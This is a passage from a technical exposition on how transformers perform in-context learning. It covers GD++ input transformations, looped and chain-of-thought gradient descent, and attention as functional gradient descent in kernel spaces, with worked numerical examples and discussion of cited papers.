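$$\lambda \;\to\; \lambda\,(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2 .$$

The transformation shrinks large eigenvalues but hardly changes small ones, which brings the eigenvalues closer together. In the running example, the eigenvalues are 2.62 and 0.38, and the condition number is 6.9. With $\gamma = 0.2$, they become 0.59 and 0.33, and the condition number falls to 1.8. A gradient step with the best learning rate leaves up to 75% of the error when it uses the original inputs, and up to 29% when it uses the transformed inputs.

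A large $\gamma$ is risky because an eigenvalue of exactly $1/\gamma$ becomes zero, and no later layer can learn anything in that direction. Trained networks came close to this limit. In two-layer networks trained on prompts with 25 pairs, von Oswald and colleagues found $\gamma = 0.099$. Across 10,000 prompts, the eigenvalues lay between about 0.1 and 7.7, below $1/\gamma \approx 10$. On this range, the transformation reduces the ratio of the largest to the smallest possible eigenvalue from about 80 to 16. Condition numbers rose sharply once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.1.

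### How fast GD++ converges

The formula for the eigenvalues also shows what several such layers can achieve. Suppose each layer uses $\gamma = 1/(3\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue at that point. The largest eigenvalue then shrinks to 4/9 of its value, the order of the eigenvalues stays the same, and the condition number changes according to

$$\kappa \;\to\; \frac{4\kappa^3}{(3\kappa - 1)^2} .$$

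Starting from 100, the condition number falls layer by layer to 45, 20, 9.3, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07 and 1.003. It roughly halves with each layer at first, and near 1 its distance from 1 is roughly squared each time. If each layer also uses the best learning rate for its condition number, seven layers reduce the error in every direction to below a tenth of its starting value. Plain gradient descent needs about 115 steps to do this.

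Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved the general result. If the eigenvalues lie in a known range with condition number $\kappa$, GD++ can reach a relative accuracy of $\epsilon$ with a number of layers of order

$$\log \kappa + \log\log \frac{1}{\epsilon} .$$

The double logarithm is typical of second-order methods such as Newton's method, and *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports similar rates in trained transformers. The theorem shows only that suitable values of $\eta$ and $\gamma$ exist for each layer. These values also have to change from layer to layer. In the scheme above, $\gamma$ must grow by a factor of 9/4 with each layer because the inputs keep shrinking.

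### Do trained stacks run GD++?

Theorem 4 of Ahn and colleagues extends their result on critical points to layers that can transform the inputs. Each layer has a matrix $B_\ell$ in the upper block of $P W_V$, in addition to the preconditioner $A_\ell$ in its scores. Under the same assumptions as in Theorem 3, the gradient of the training loss comes arbitrarily close to zero among networks with

$$A_\ell = a_\ell\, \Sigma^{-1}, \qquad B_\ell = b_\ell\, I .$$

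These networks combine preconditioning fixed by the distribution with preconditioning computed from the prompt. If $\Sigma$ is the identity, the algorithm is GD++ up to the step sizes. As before, the theorem does not establish whether better weights exist.

In their experiment with three layers, ten context pairs and five dimensions, training again brought the loss close to zero. The matrices $B_\ell$ approached multiples of the identity, and the $A_\ell$ approached multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$. The preconditioners grew from layer to layer, so the network took a small step first and its largest step at the end. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the better conditioning of the later inputs. Shrinking inputs probably contribute too, since smaller inputs need a larger learning rate for the same step.

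Von Oswald and colleagues had put fewer restrictions on the weights. They compared the networks' predictions, and how these change with the query, with those of tuned gradient descent and GD++:

- **Two layers with shared weights.** Early in training the network resembled plain gradient descent. By the end it did better than that and matched GD++ with a single $\eta$ and a single $\gamma$ almost perfectly. Weights halfway between the trained network and the GD++ construction also worked as well as either.
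- **Five layers with separate weights.** The loss came close to zero. GD++ matched the network almost perfectly once each step had its own $\eta$ and $\gamma$, ten numbers in all. But here the halfway weights had a higher loss, which von Oswald and colleagues put down to rescalings between layers that their correction doesn't cover.
- **Ten layers with shared weights.** This network also followed GD++, but it did worse than the five separate layers. The calculation above suggests why, since the best $\eta$ and $\gamma$ differ from layer to layer.
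- **Twelve layers with feed-forward networks and four heads.** The predictions still closely resembled GD++, though the network had far more freedom to do something else.

The weights give the most direct evidence. In a three-layer network with shared weights, the trained product $P W_V$ was close to diagonal, with equal entries for all the input coordinates and a different one for the label, as in the construction. For the deeper networks, the evidence is mainly that their predictions resemble those of gradient descent. The resemblance weakened when von Oswald and colleagues tested the five-layer network on inputs far from its training range. In networks with more than two layers, they also clipped all token entries to between −10 and 10, both in the network and in the gradient descent it was compared with, which limits how far either could diverge in such tests.

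### Where GD++ falls short

The regression tasks in these experiments had no noise. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear attention networks on prompts with different amounts of label noise. The best weights for a noisy prompt are smaller than for a clean one, so a good method has to estimate the noise first. GD++ can't do this because it computes its preconditioner from the inputs alone and its prediction is a linear function of the labels, so it treats noisy and clean labels alike. With 20 pairs and ten dimensions, networks restricted to GD++ did about as well as ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) with one fixed penalty for all prompts.

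Networks without this restriction did much better. With five or more layers, they matched or beat a version of ridge regression that estimates the noise from each prompt and has two further tuned parameters. Diagonal weight matrices were usually enough. A layer with diagonal matrices has the two terms of GD++ and two more that use the labels. One rescales the label slots according to the sum of their squares. The other mixes labels into the inputs, which can make the next gradient step shorter when the residuals are large.

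Even so, no choice of weights takes linear attention beyond a linear model. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that in every layer of such a network, with any number of heads, the label slots have the form

$$a_\ell\, y_i - w_\ell^\top x_i \ \text{ for the context pairs}, \qquad -w_\ell^\top x \ \text{ for the query.}$$

The number $a_\ell$ and the vector $w_\ell$ can depend on the context in complicated ways, but they are the same for every token. The network can therefore use many different algorithms to find good linear weights, but it can't fit a curve. For long prompts with standard Gaussian inputs and noise-free linear labels, the label slots in any layer almost always have a cosine similarity of at most 0.1 with the squares of the first input coordinate.

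## Looped layers and written-out iterates

In the stacked constructions, each extra step of gradient descent requires another layer. If all the steps are alike, a looped transformer can perform them by applying a single layer repeatedly. By the same induction as for stacked layers, $T$ loops of the one-step layer carry out $T$ steps of gradient descent with a fixed learning rate.

Looping reduces the number of parameters but not the amount of computation. With 20 input dimensions, a preconditioner $A$ has 400 entries, so 50 separate layers need 20,000 parameters, while one looped layer needs 400 however many times it runs. Looping doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. When Gatmiry and Saunshi trained both kinds of network on uncorrelated inputs with ten dimensions, one layer looped $T$ times reached roughly the same loss as $T$ separate layers.

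### How many loops a prompt needs

Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is positive, so that the context determines the weights, and let $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$. Each loop multiplies the error along an eigenvector by $1 - \lambda/\lambda_{\max}$. This factor is largest for the smallest eigenvalue, where it equals $1 - 1/\kappa$. Since $1 - z \le e^{-z}$,

$$\lVert W_T - W^* \rVert \;\le\; \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^T \lVert W_0 - W^* \rVert \;\le\; e^{-T/\kappa}\, \lVert W_0 - W^* \rVert .$$

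Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency*, prove an error of order $e^{-T/(2\kappa)}$ for a looped linear transformer. The extra 2 comes from a general lemma on convex functions, which only guarantees that the squared error shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/\kappa$ per step. In their task, roughly the reverse of regression, the network receives a number $c$ and must output a vector whose inner product with the true, unit-length weight vector is $c$. The loop keeps a weight estimate in the last token and returns $c$ times this estimate.

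More context pairs improve the conditioning. With four input dimensions, Chen and colleagues measured an average $\kappa$ of 4.57 for 16 pairs and 1.62 for 128. By the first bound above, cutting the error to a thousandth takes at most 28 loops at the higher value and 8 at the lower one. (Their experiment ran gradient descent itself, not a trained transformer.)

The learning rate is a problem for a trained loop, which has to use the same weights for every prompt. Chen and colleagues write the value $1/\lambda_{\max}$ directly into the definition of the layer, but that value depends on the prompt.

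### One step size for all prompts

Suppose half the prompts have $S = I$ and the other half have $S = 100\,I$. Both kinds are perfectly conditioned, so a single step with the right learning rate would solve either. A loop that uses one learning rate for both does best with $\eta = 2/101$. Each pass then reduces the error to 99/101 of its previous size, so it takes 231 passes to bring the error down to 1% of its initial size.

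So the relevant ratio is that between the largest and the smallest eigenvalue in the whole collection of prompts. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, compare architectures on this basis. If all eigenvalues lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, looped gradient descent reaches a relative error of $\epsilon$ in a number of loops of order

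$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} .$$

If each layer has its own step size, only about $\sqrt{\beta/\alpha}\,\ln(1/\epsilon)$ layers are needed. After $T$ layers, the error along an eigenvector is multiplied by the product of the factors $1 - \eta_\ell \lambda$, which is a polynomial in $\lambda$ with a zero at every $1/\eta_\ell$. Placing these zeros at those of a suitably scaled Chebyshev polynomial keeps the product small over the whole range of eigenvalues. For eigenvalues between 1 and 100, 27 layers reduce the error to 1% of its initial value, which took the looped layer 231 passes. As long as the layers leave the inputs unchanged, no choice of preconditioners can do much better than this square-root dependence on $\beta/\alpha$. If the layers can transform the inputs, a looped version of Newton's method needs only about $\ln(\beta/\alpha)$ passes.

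Separate step sizes can make the network fail on prompts unlike those in training, though. A two-layer network with learning rates of 1 and 1/8 exactly solves training prompts with $S = I$ or $S = 8I$, because each layer removes the error for one of them. But on a new prompt with $S = 4.5\,I$, the error is $(1 - 4.5)(1 - 4.5/8) = -1.53$ times the initial error, so the network does worse than if it had answered zero. A single layer applied twice with $\eta = 2/9$ leaves about 60% of the error on both kinds of training prompt, but it never does worse than that when $S$ is a multiple of $I$ between them.

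Gatmiry and colleagues prove that this can get much worse with depth. For some training distributions, a network of separate layers can have zero training loss while its loss on slightly different prompts grows at least ninefold with every layer. Looped networks avoid this if the training prompts include enough large eigenvalues in every direction, because the shared step then has to be safe for them. In experiments with a handful of training covariances, looped networks also did better on test covariances near the training ones, most clearly with only two training covariances. The loss can fall from layer to layer for every possible covariance only if the layers share their weights.

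### What training a loop can guarantee

Gatmiry and Saunshi asked whether training finds the looped construction. They trained only the preconditioner $A$ and fixed the other weights. For inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ and true weights with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = \mathbb{E}\,\operatorname{tr}\big(I - A^{1/2} S A^{1/2}\big)^{2T} .$$

The global minimum lies close to $A = \Sigma^{-1}$ if the prompts are long enough. The loss isn't convex, so gradient descent might in principle get stuck elsewhere. For $\Sigma = I$ they rule this out by showing that

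$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(A) \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{16}\, \mathcal{L}(A)^{(2T-1)/T}$$

as long as the loss is above a certain floor. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the loss falls at a rate equal to the left-hand side. It therefore can't stall before it reaches the floor.

The bound on the lowest loss is high, and it rises with the number of loops $T$. For $d$ input dimensions and $N$ context pairs, it is $8Td^2 4^T/\sqrt{N}$, provided this is at most 1. With two loops and ten input dimensions, meeting that condition requires about 655 million context pairs. The bound then guarantees only a loss below 1, while always answering zero would give a loss of 10. With that many pairs, a single gradient step would already reach a loss of 0.0000002.

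In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), Huang, Wang and Lee point out this weakness. The loss of a single step is of order $d^2/N$, which is smaller than the looped guarantee for every choice of $N$, $d$ and $T$. The weakness comes from Gatmiry and Saunshi's estimate, not from the network. They bounded the average powers of $S$ with a counting argument whose error terms grow with $T$. Huang and colleagues instead use the fact that $S$ is close to the identity with high probability once $N$ exceeds $d$ by enough logarithmic factors. The powers of $I - SA$ then stay close to those of $I - A$, which shrink as $A$ approaches the identity.

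With this estimate, the floor falls roughly like $(T^2 d \log^2 d / N)^T$, so extra loops help. About $\log d$ loops bring the loss below any chosen power of $1/d$, and two loops give a strictly lower asymptotic loss than a single step. Chen and colleagues also criticise the old bound for needing exponentially many examples, but their own bound holds for weights set by hand and doesn't show what training can reach.

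Experiments had always given better results than the theory suggested. Gatmiry and Saunshi found that the loss converged even with fewer context pairs than input dimensions. Loops trained with two or five passes kept improving when run for more passes at test time, including on inputs with a different covariance. The one-step layer of von Oswald and colleagues had diverged when repeated in this way. The exponent $2T$ in the training loss suggests a reason: training on several steps gives more weight to any direction in which a step enlarges the error, so it favours a step that can be repeated without diverging. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that more loops also lower the loss in classification.

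### Writing each estimate into the prompt

A language model can also iterate by writing an intermediate result as a new token, reading it back with the rest of the prompt, and continuing from there. This is chain of thought, in which a model produces reasoning steps before the answer. Huang and colleagues apply it to regression and have the network output the weight vector instead of a query's label.

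Each token has four slots, for an input, a label, a weight estimate and a marker. The context tokens are $(x_i, y_i, 0, 0)$, and after them comes a token $(0, 0, w_0, 1)$ with the starting estimate. Number the slots 1 to 4, and let the subscripts give the row and column of a block. The only nonzero blocks of the weights are then

$$(W_K^\top W_Q)_{13} = I, \qquad (W_K^\top W_Q)_{24} = -1, \qquad (P W_V)_{31} = -\frac{\eta}{N}\, I .$$

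The score between context token $i$ and the latest estimate $w_t$ is $x_i^\top w_t - y_i$, the error of the current model on that pair. The value is $-\frac{\eta}{N} x_i$ in the weight slot. Summing over the context and adding the old token gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (x_i^\top w_t - y_i)\,x_i ,$$

which is one gradient step. In Proposition 1 the roles were reversed: the errors were the values, and the scores compared inputs. Earlier estimates have an empty input slot, so their values are zero and they don't interfere.

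For the running example with context pairs (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3, and $\eta = 1$, the first pass computes scores of −2 and −3 and writes the weights $(2.5, 1.5)$. The second pass reads these weights, computes scores of 0.5 and 1, and writes $(1.75, 1)$. The stacked layers represented the same weights only implicitly, through the residuals in their label slots. Here, each step adds its estimate to the sequence as one new token, and the context and earlier estimates stay unchanged.

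### Learning to write gradient steps

Without written steps, a single linear layer is limited to one gradient step, which leaves a large error when there are few context pairs. Huang and colleagues prove that the same layer can recover the weights almost exactly with about $\log d$ written steps. If $S$ is near the identity and $\eta = 0.4$, each step multiplies the squared error by about 0.36. For $d = 1000$, 14 steps reduce it from 1000 to below 0.001.

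Huang and colleagues then show that gradient flow finds these weights from a suitable starting point, in which most blocks are zero. The training sequences contain the true iterates of gradient descent, and the network has to predict the next one from them. At test time it has only its own outputs, so small errors could build up from step to step. They prove that the accumulated error stays small, even for a moderately different input covariance and for more steps than in training. In an experiment with ten dimensions and 20 context pairs, a randomly initialised layer learned the weights above, apart from a rescaling. The loss was close to zero with ten written steps and kept falling as the number of steps increased to 40.

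This is stronger than an existence proof, but the training data already contained the algorithm, so the network learned to imitate gradient descent rather than discover it. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) trains the layer to predict the weights directly, with no gradient descent steps to imitate, and lets it write out steps only at test time.

Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, remove the teacher halfway. Their network first learns to imitate gradient descent. In a second stage it works from its own outputs, and the training loss measures how far each estimate is from the true weights. The network then moves to a faster algorithm, the heavy-ball method, which adds a fraction of the previous move to every step:

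$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla L(w_t) + \mu_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}) .$$

The written-out format makes this possible because $w_{t-1}$ is still in the sequence. The network needs positional encodings on the estimates to find it. These encodings also let the coefficients change from step to step. Without them, the second stage did not clearly improve on gradient descent.

Cai and Cao prove that in the second half of the run, each estimate is close to the heavy-ball estimate from one step earlier. They let $N$ grow in proportion to $d$, because with much longer prompts $S$ would approach the identity and momentum would have no advantage. The theorem is narrow because it covers a number of steps that grows only like the fourth root of $\log d$ and needs very large $d$ for high accuracy. The experiments are more convincing, since networks with 12 or 16 input dimensions closely matched a tuned heavy-ball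 method over 24 steps. The first stage was necessary, however, because training on the true weights from a random start always broke down with infinite or undefined gradients.

### A loop that runs programs

So far the algorithm has been in the weights and the data in the prompt. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput et al., 2023) puts the algorithm in the prompt as well. The weights implement a small processor, and the input has three parts: a list of commands, a memory and a scratchpad. Each column of the input has a binary address. On each pass of the loop, the network copies the current command to the scratchpad, fetches the data it refers to, computes the result, writes it to memory and determines which command comes next.

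Attention fetches the data much as in the copying layer, with the wanted address as the query vector. The scratchpad also holds this address, so the query matches both the scratchpad and the wanted data, and attention returns the average of the scratchpad's old content and that data. The feed-forward network doubles the average and subtracts the old content, which leaves the data.

A single command, SUBLEQ, is enough for a general-purpose computer, given unlimited memory. It subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a given command if the result is zero or less. A program can use this to count down from 50 and stop after 50 repetitions. Giannou and colleagues implement SUBLEQ with nine layers and two attention heads. A more flexible command replaces the subtraction with functions such as matrix multiplication. With this command, 13 layers are enough to invert matrices, find leading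 eigenvectors by power iteration, or train a small neural network by stochastic gradient descent. A longer program needs more passes through the same layers but no additional layers.

This design is a much less plausible account of in-context learning than the linear loop, and Giannou and colleagues warn that it has nothing in common with how real language models are trained. Training can produce some of these algorithms in simpler form. In *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026), a single trained layer performs the power iteration update, and its error falls exponentially with the number of loops.

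A loop with more freedom need not do one step of an algorithm per pass. *Inside the Loop* (2026) examines transformers that learned to follow a chain of pointers through a list. Most took about one hop per pass when they had enough passes, and several when they didn't. Networks with separate layers and eight times as many parameters failed under the same training, but succeeded with a lower learning rate or supervision of the intermediate layers. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), a network that had to make eight hops in six passes advanced quickly in some passes and slowly in others, then stayed at the answer if the loop continued. Although the weights were the same on every pass, the tokens changed, and a block with nonlinear parts can respond to them differently each time.

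## Gradient descent in a kernel space for nonlinear regression

The constructions so far can fit only linear rules. For example, with the rule $y = x^2$, the context pairs 1 → 1 and −1 → 1, and the query 2, the correct answer is 4. One gradient step from a weight of zero instead predicts $\frac{\eta}{2}\,(1 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 2) = 0$ for every learning rate. The residuals stay at 1, so further layers also predict 0.

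Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025) show in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* that, for Gaussian inputs and any fixed target function, no stack of linear attention layers has a lower expected loss than the best linear function of the query plus a constant.

How much this matters depends on the target function. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, study labels of the form $f(w^\top x)$, with a new $w$ for each prompt. They show that a single linear attention layer learns only the linear part of $f$, and that the remainder acts like label noise, which more training data can't remove. For $f = \sin$ and a standard Gaussian $w^\top x$, this remainder is about 15% of the label variance. For $f(z) = z^2$, it is all of the variance, and longer prompts don't change the error.

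### An MLP that supplies features

The one-step construction works for any inputs, including inputs that an earlier part of the network has transformed. In their Proposition 2, von Oswald and colleagues therefore put an MLP $m$ before the attention layer. If the MLP replaces each $x_i$ by a feature vector $m(x_i)$ and leaves the labels alone, the attention layer takes a gradient step on

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert W m(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2 .$$

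The model is still linear in its weights but no longer in $x$. With $m(x) = (x, x^2)$, the two context inputs become (1, 1) and (−1, 1). One step from zero with $\eta = 1$ gives $W = \frac{1}{2}\,[(1, 1) + (-1, 1)] = (0, 1)$. This is the rule $y = x^2$, so the prediction for the query 2 is 4.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves. In each task the labels were $a \sin(x + \rho)$, with a random amplitude $a$ between 0.1 and 5 and a random phase $\rho$ between 0 and $\pi$, and the context had ten pairs. Because

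$$a \sin(x + \rho) = (a\cos\rho)\,\sin x + (a \sin\rho)\,\cos x ,$$

an MLP that computes $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ would turn every such task into linear regression with two weights. Their network had an MLP with 160 hidden units and one linear attention layer. They compared it with a copy whose attention weights they fixed to the one-step construction, so that training could change only the parts before it. From the same initial weights, the two networks reached similar losses and learned almost the same curves, both before and after the attention layer. The MLP also received the labels of the context pairs, however, so it could do more than compute features of $x$.

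Trained transformers with more layers can split the computation in the same way. In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) generated labels by applying a fixed MLP to the inputs and then a linear function that changed with each prompt. In the trained networks, the lower layers computed the MLP's outputs and the upper layers fitted the linear function. To check this, they extracted the upper layers, added a new trainable embedding, and found that these layers could do linear regression almost optimally.

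The width of the tokens limits this approach. A quadratic function of $d$ variables has $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ coefficients, or 231 for $d = 20$. Sun and colleagues prove that if a token has room for fewer features, the loss of a single block is at least the number of missing features, for random coefficients of variance 1, whatever the feed-forward network or prompt length. Several blocks can instead each compute some of the products and take a gradient step on only the coefficients of those products. A width of $2d + 1$, or 41 for $d = 20$, is then enough, but the network needs more layers. In an experiment with four variables and 15 coefficients, deep networks with room for only 12 features learned quadratic functions far better than six layers of linear attention did.

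Attention can also build the features itself. In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply a ReLU to the attention scores and use positional encodings to select which entries to multiply. A shallow network of this kind computes exact powers of $x$ or the pieces of a spline, and a final linear attention layer fits their coefficients.

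### Kernels and the functions they define

After one step from zero, the prediction is $\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i\, m(x_i)^\top m(x)$, so it depends on the features only through their inner products. In the example, the inner product is

$$K(x, x') = x x' + x^2 x'^2 .$$

The query 2 has a score of 6 with the input 1 and a score of 2 with the input −1, and the prediction is $(6 + 2)/2 = 4$. An attention layer that computed $K$ directly would not need the MLP.

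A kernel is a function $K(x, x')$ that equals an inner product of feature vectors. An equivalent test is that $K$ is symmetric and that, for any list of inputs, the matrix with entries $K(x_i, x_j)$ has no negative eigenvalues. The feature vectors may be infinitely long. For numbers $x$ and $x'$, the exponential kernel is

$$e^{x x'} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{(x x')^k}{k!} ,$$

so its features are $x^k / \sqrt{k!}$ for every $k$. No MLP of finite width can list them all, but their inner product is a single exponential. The ReLU of an inner product, $\max(0, x^\top x')$, is not a kernel. For four unit vectors spaced 45 degrees apart, its matrix has an eigenvalue of about −0.14.

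Every kernel also defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. If we hold one argument fixed at $z$, the kernel becomes a function of the other, written $K(\cdot, z)$. The space contains all weighted sums of such functions and their limits. In the example, $K(\cdot, 1)$ is $x + x^2$ and $K(\cdot, -1)$ is $-x + x^2$, and their weighted sums are all the functions $ax + bx^2$. The inner product on the space satisfies

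$$\langle f, K(\cdot, z) \rangle = f(z) ,$$

so taking the inner product with $K(\cdot, z)$ evaluates a function at $z$. In the example, the inner product of two functions is that of their coefficients. For $f = ax + bx^2$ and $z = 1$, it gives $a \cdot 1 + b \cdot 1 = f(1)$, as it should.

### Gradient descent on a function

In functional gradient descent, the variable is the function $f$ itself. Take the loss $L(f) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)^2$ and move $f$ a small distance $t$ in the direction of another function $h$. At $t = 0$ the loss changes at the rate

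$$\sum_{i=1}^N (f(x_i) - y_i)\,h(x_i) = \Big\langle \sum_{i=1}^N (f(x_i) - y_i)\,K(\cdot, x_i),\; h \Big\rangle .$$

The right-hand side uses the evaluation rule to replace $h(x_i)$ by an inner product. The gradient is the function that stands next to $h$, so a step of size $r$ against it is

$$f_{\ell+1} = f_\ell + r \sum_{i=1}^N \big(y_i - f_\ell(x_i)\big)\,K(\cdot, x_i) .$$

Each context pair adds a copy of the kernel centred on its input and scaled by its residual.

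Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, prove in their Proposition 1 that attention computes exactly this if its score function is $K$. The keys and query vectors are the inputs, and the value is the label slot times −1. If $s_j$ is the label slot of token $j$, one layer computes

$$s_j \leftarrow s_j - r \sum_{i=1}^N s_i\,K(x_i, x_j) .$$

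The proof is the same induction as for stacked linear layers, with $K(x_i, x_j)$ in place of $x_i^\top x_j$. If $f_0 = 0$, the context slots after $\ell$ layers contain the residuals $y_i - f_\ell(x_i)$, and the query's slot contains $-f_\ell(x)$. The network represents the function only through its values at the $N + 1$ inputs in the prompt.

When $K(x, x') = x^\top x'$ and $r = \eta/N$, the function is $f_\ell(x) = W_\ell x$, and the layer is the usual one for plain gradient descent. Cheng and colleagues rescale the gradient to length 1, so their matching $r$ depends on the prompt. We use the ordinary gradient here, so the same $r$ works as a step size for every prompt.

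Dragutinović and colleagues prove the corresponding result for classification, where one gradient step from zero on the cross-entropy loss gives the class probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}\big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i K(x_i, x)\big)$. *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent* (Mishra, Patel and Tewari, 2025) extends the construction to prompts whose inputs and labels are functions, such as the initial state of a physical system paired with its state at a later time.

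### When the kernel matches the data

Two kernels can fit the same context and still disagree about the query. With the exponential kernel, descent on the pairs 1 → 1 and −1 → 1 converges to

$$f(x) = \frac{e^x + e^{-x}}{e + e^{-1}} .$$

Like $x^2$, this function equals 1 at both context inputs, but it equals 2.44 rather than 4 at the query 2. Which prediction is better depends on how the labels were generated.

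Suppose they come from a Gaussian process with kernel $K$. This is a random function whose values at any list of inputs are jointly Gaussian, here with mean zero and covariance $K(x_i, x_j)$. Let $G$ be the matrix of kernel values between the context inputs, $g$ the vector of kernel values between these inputs and the query, and $Y$ the vector of labels. The Bayes-optimal prediction, which has the lowest expected squared error given the context, is then the standard formula for a conditional Gaussian mean:

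$$\hat y = g^\top G^{-1} Y .$$

Each attention layer multiplies the vector of residuals by $I - rG$. The prediction adds up the contributions of all layers, so after $T$ layers it is

$$f_T(x) = g^\top \Big[\, r \sum_{\ell=0}^{T-1} (I - rG)^\ell \Big]\, Y .$$

The bracket is a geometric series for the inverse:

$$G^{-1} = r \sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty} (I - rG)^\ell .$$

The iteration converges if $|1 - r\lambda| < 1$ for every eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $G$. This requires $G$ to be invertible and $r$ to lie between 0 and $2/\lambda_{\max}$. Under these conditions, the prediction approaches the Bayes-optimal one as depth grows (Proposition 2 of Cheng and colleagues).

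The paper's proof gives the condition on the step size as $r < \lambda_{\max}$, which must be a mistake. In the example with the exponential kernel, the eigenvalues are 3.09 and 2.35. This condition would allow $r = 1$, but each layer would then multiply the residuals by −2.09. The step size must instead be below 0.65. With $r = 0.3$, the predictions are 2.26 after one layer and 2.42 after two, and they converge to 2.44.

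For inputs of length 1, the eigenvalues of the exponential kernel's matrix add up to $eN$, so $r = 1/(eN)$ is safe for every prompt with $N$ pairs. If $G$ is not invertible, as happens when the kernel is linear and there are more pairs than input dimensions, the series diverges, but the predictions still converge because noise-free labels have no component along the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero.

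As in linear regression, gradient descent needs many layers to converge along directions with small eigenvalues. The proposition assumes noiseless labels. With noisy labels, the optimal formula adds the noise variance to the diagonal of $G$, and a network that ran plain gradient descent to convergence would fit the noise.

### Experiments with matching and mismatched attention

Cheng and colleagues tested whether matching the attention function to the data matters in trained networks. They drew five-dimensional inputs and generated labels from Gaussian processes with covariances based on the inner product of the inputs, its ReLU or its exponential. The ReLU is not a kernel, so they replaced negative eigenvalues of its covariance matrix with their absolute values. They trained networks with linear, ReLU, exponential or softmax attention on each kind of label. One set of experiments varied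 the number of examples with the depth fixed at three layers, and another varied the depth from one to eight layers.

| Labels | Context pairs | Layers | Most accurate attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | varied | 3 | linear |
| ReLU | varied | 3 | ReLU |
| ReLU | 6 or 14 | 1 to 8 | ReLU |
| Exponential | 6 or more | 3 | softmax |
| Exponential | 14 | 6 or more | softmax and exponential almost equal |
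| Exponential | 6 | 5 or more | exponential |

Among the non-softmax variants, attention with the matching kernel generally did best. Softmax attention, which uses the same exponentials but divides them by their total, beat the matching kernel when there were few layers and many examples. This doesn't contradict Proposition 2, which applies at infinite depth rather than after three steps. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax attention needs fewer steps but uses the examples less efficiently. With six examples, exponential attention did best once the network had five layers, which fits this conjecture.

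ReLU attention worked best for ReLU labels, but with 14 examples its error stayed well above the Bayes-optimal error, and adding layers did not seem to close the gap. This is probably because the optimal prediction uses the covariance matrix with changed eigenvalues, while the attention scores give the original matrix, and a single head may have no easy way to convert between them.

The networks could also transform their inputs from layer to layer, which Proposition 1 doesn't include, so a mismatched score function could partly offset its disadvantage. To see whether training finds the construction, Cheng and colleagues examined the weights of three-layer networks trained with 30 examples. In most combinations of labels and attention, the product of the key and query matrices approached a multiple of the inverse input covariance, as the construction requires for inputs with correlated coordinates.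 In a few cases, some matrices stopped getting closer to the form the construction requires when they still differed from it by about 20% of their size. Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether training had stalled or had found a different solution.

### Several kernels in one layer

Sun and colleagues object that this approach needs a new attention mechanism for each class of functions. Having several heads reduces the problem, because the sum of two kernels is also a kernel. If the heads of a layer use the same values and step size but different kernels $K_1, \dots, K_H$, adding their outputs has the same effect as adding their scores. Each head can also apply its own matrix $G_s$ to the inputs first. In Proposition 3, Cheng and colleagues show that such a layer takes a functional gradient step with the kernel

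$$K(u, v) = \sum_{s=1}^{H} K_s(G_s u,\, G_s v) ,$$

and that the prediction again approaches the Bayes-optimal one if the labels come from a Gaussian process with this combined kernel.

They tested a layer with one linear and one exponential head on prompts with 14 examples. It matched purely linear attention on linear labels and purely exponential attention on exponential labels. They then generated labels with the kernel

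$$K(u, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(u_3 v_3 + u_4 v_4 + u_5 v_5)\big) ,$$

which is linear in two coordinates and exponential in the other three. Here the two-headed network did better than either network with a single head. Cheng and colleagues conclude that one multi-head transformer can make near-optimal predictions without knowing the data distribution in advance. That is true of the architecture, but they retrained the weights for each kind of label, so the network learned during training, and not from the prompt, how to combine the two kernels.

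## Softmax attention and its normaliser

If the keys and queries are the input vectors themselves, the exponentials in softmax attention are values of the exponential kernel. But the softmax also divides them by their sum, the normaliser, and the resulting weights are not a kernel. Take the context pairs (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3 again. The token for (1, 0) has a score of 1 with both keys, so its weight on (1, 1) is 0.5. The token for (1, 1) has scores of 1 and 2, so its weight on (1, 0) is 0.269. A kernel would be symmetric, and its value would depend only on its two inputs, but adding a third pair would change both of these weights. The proof that attention performs functional gradient descent therefore doesn't cover the softmax.

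### An average of the labels

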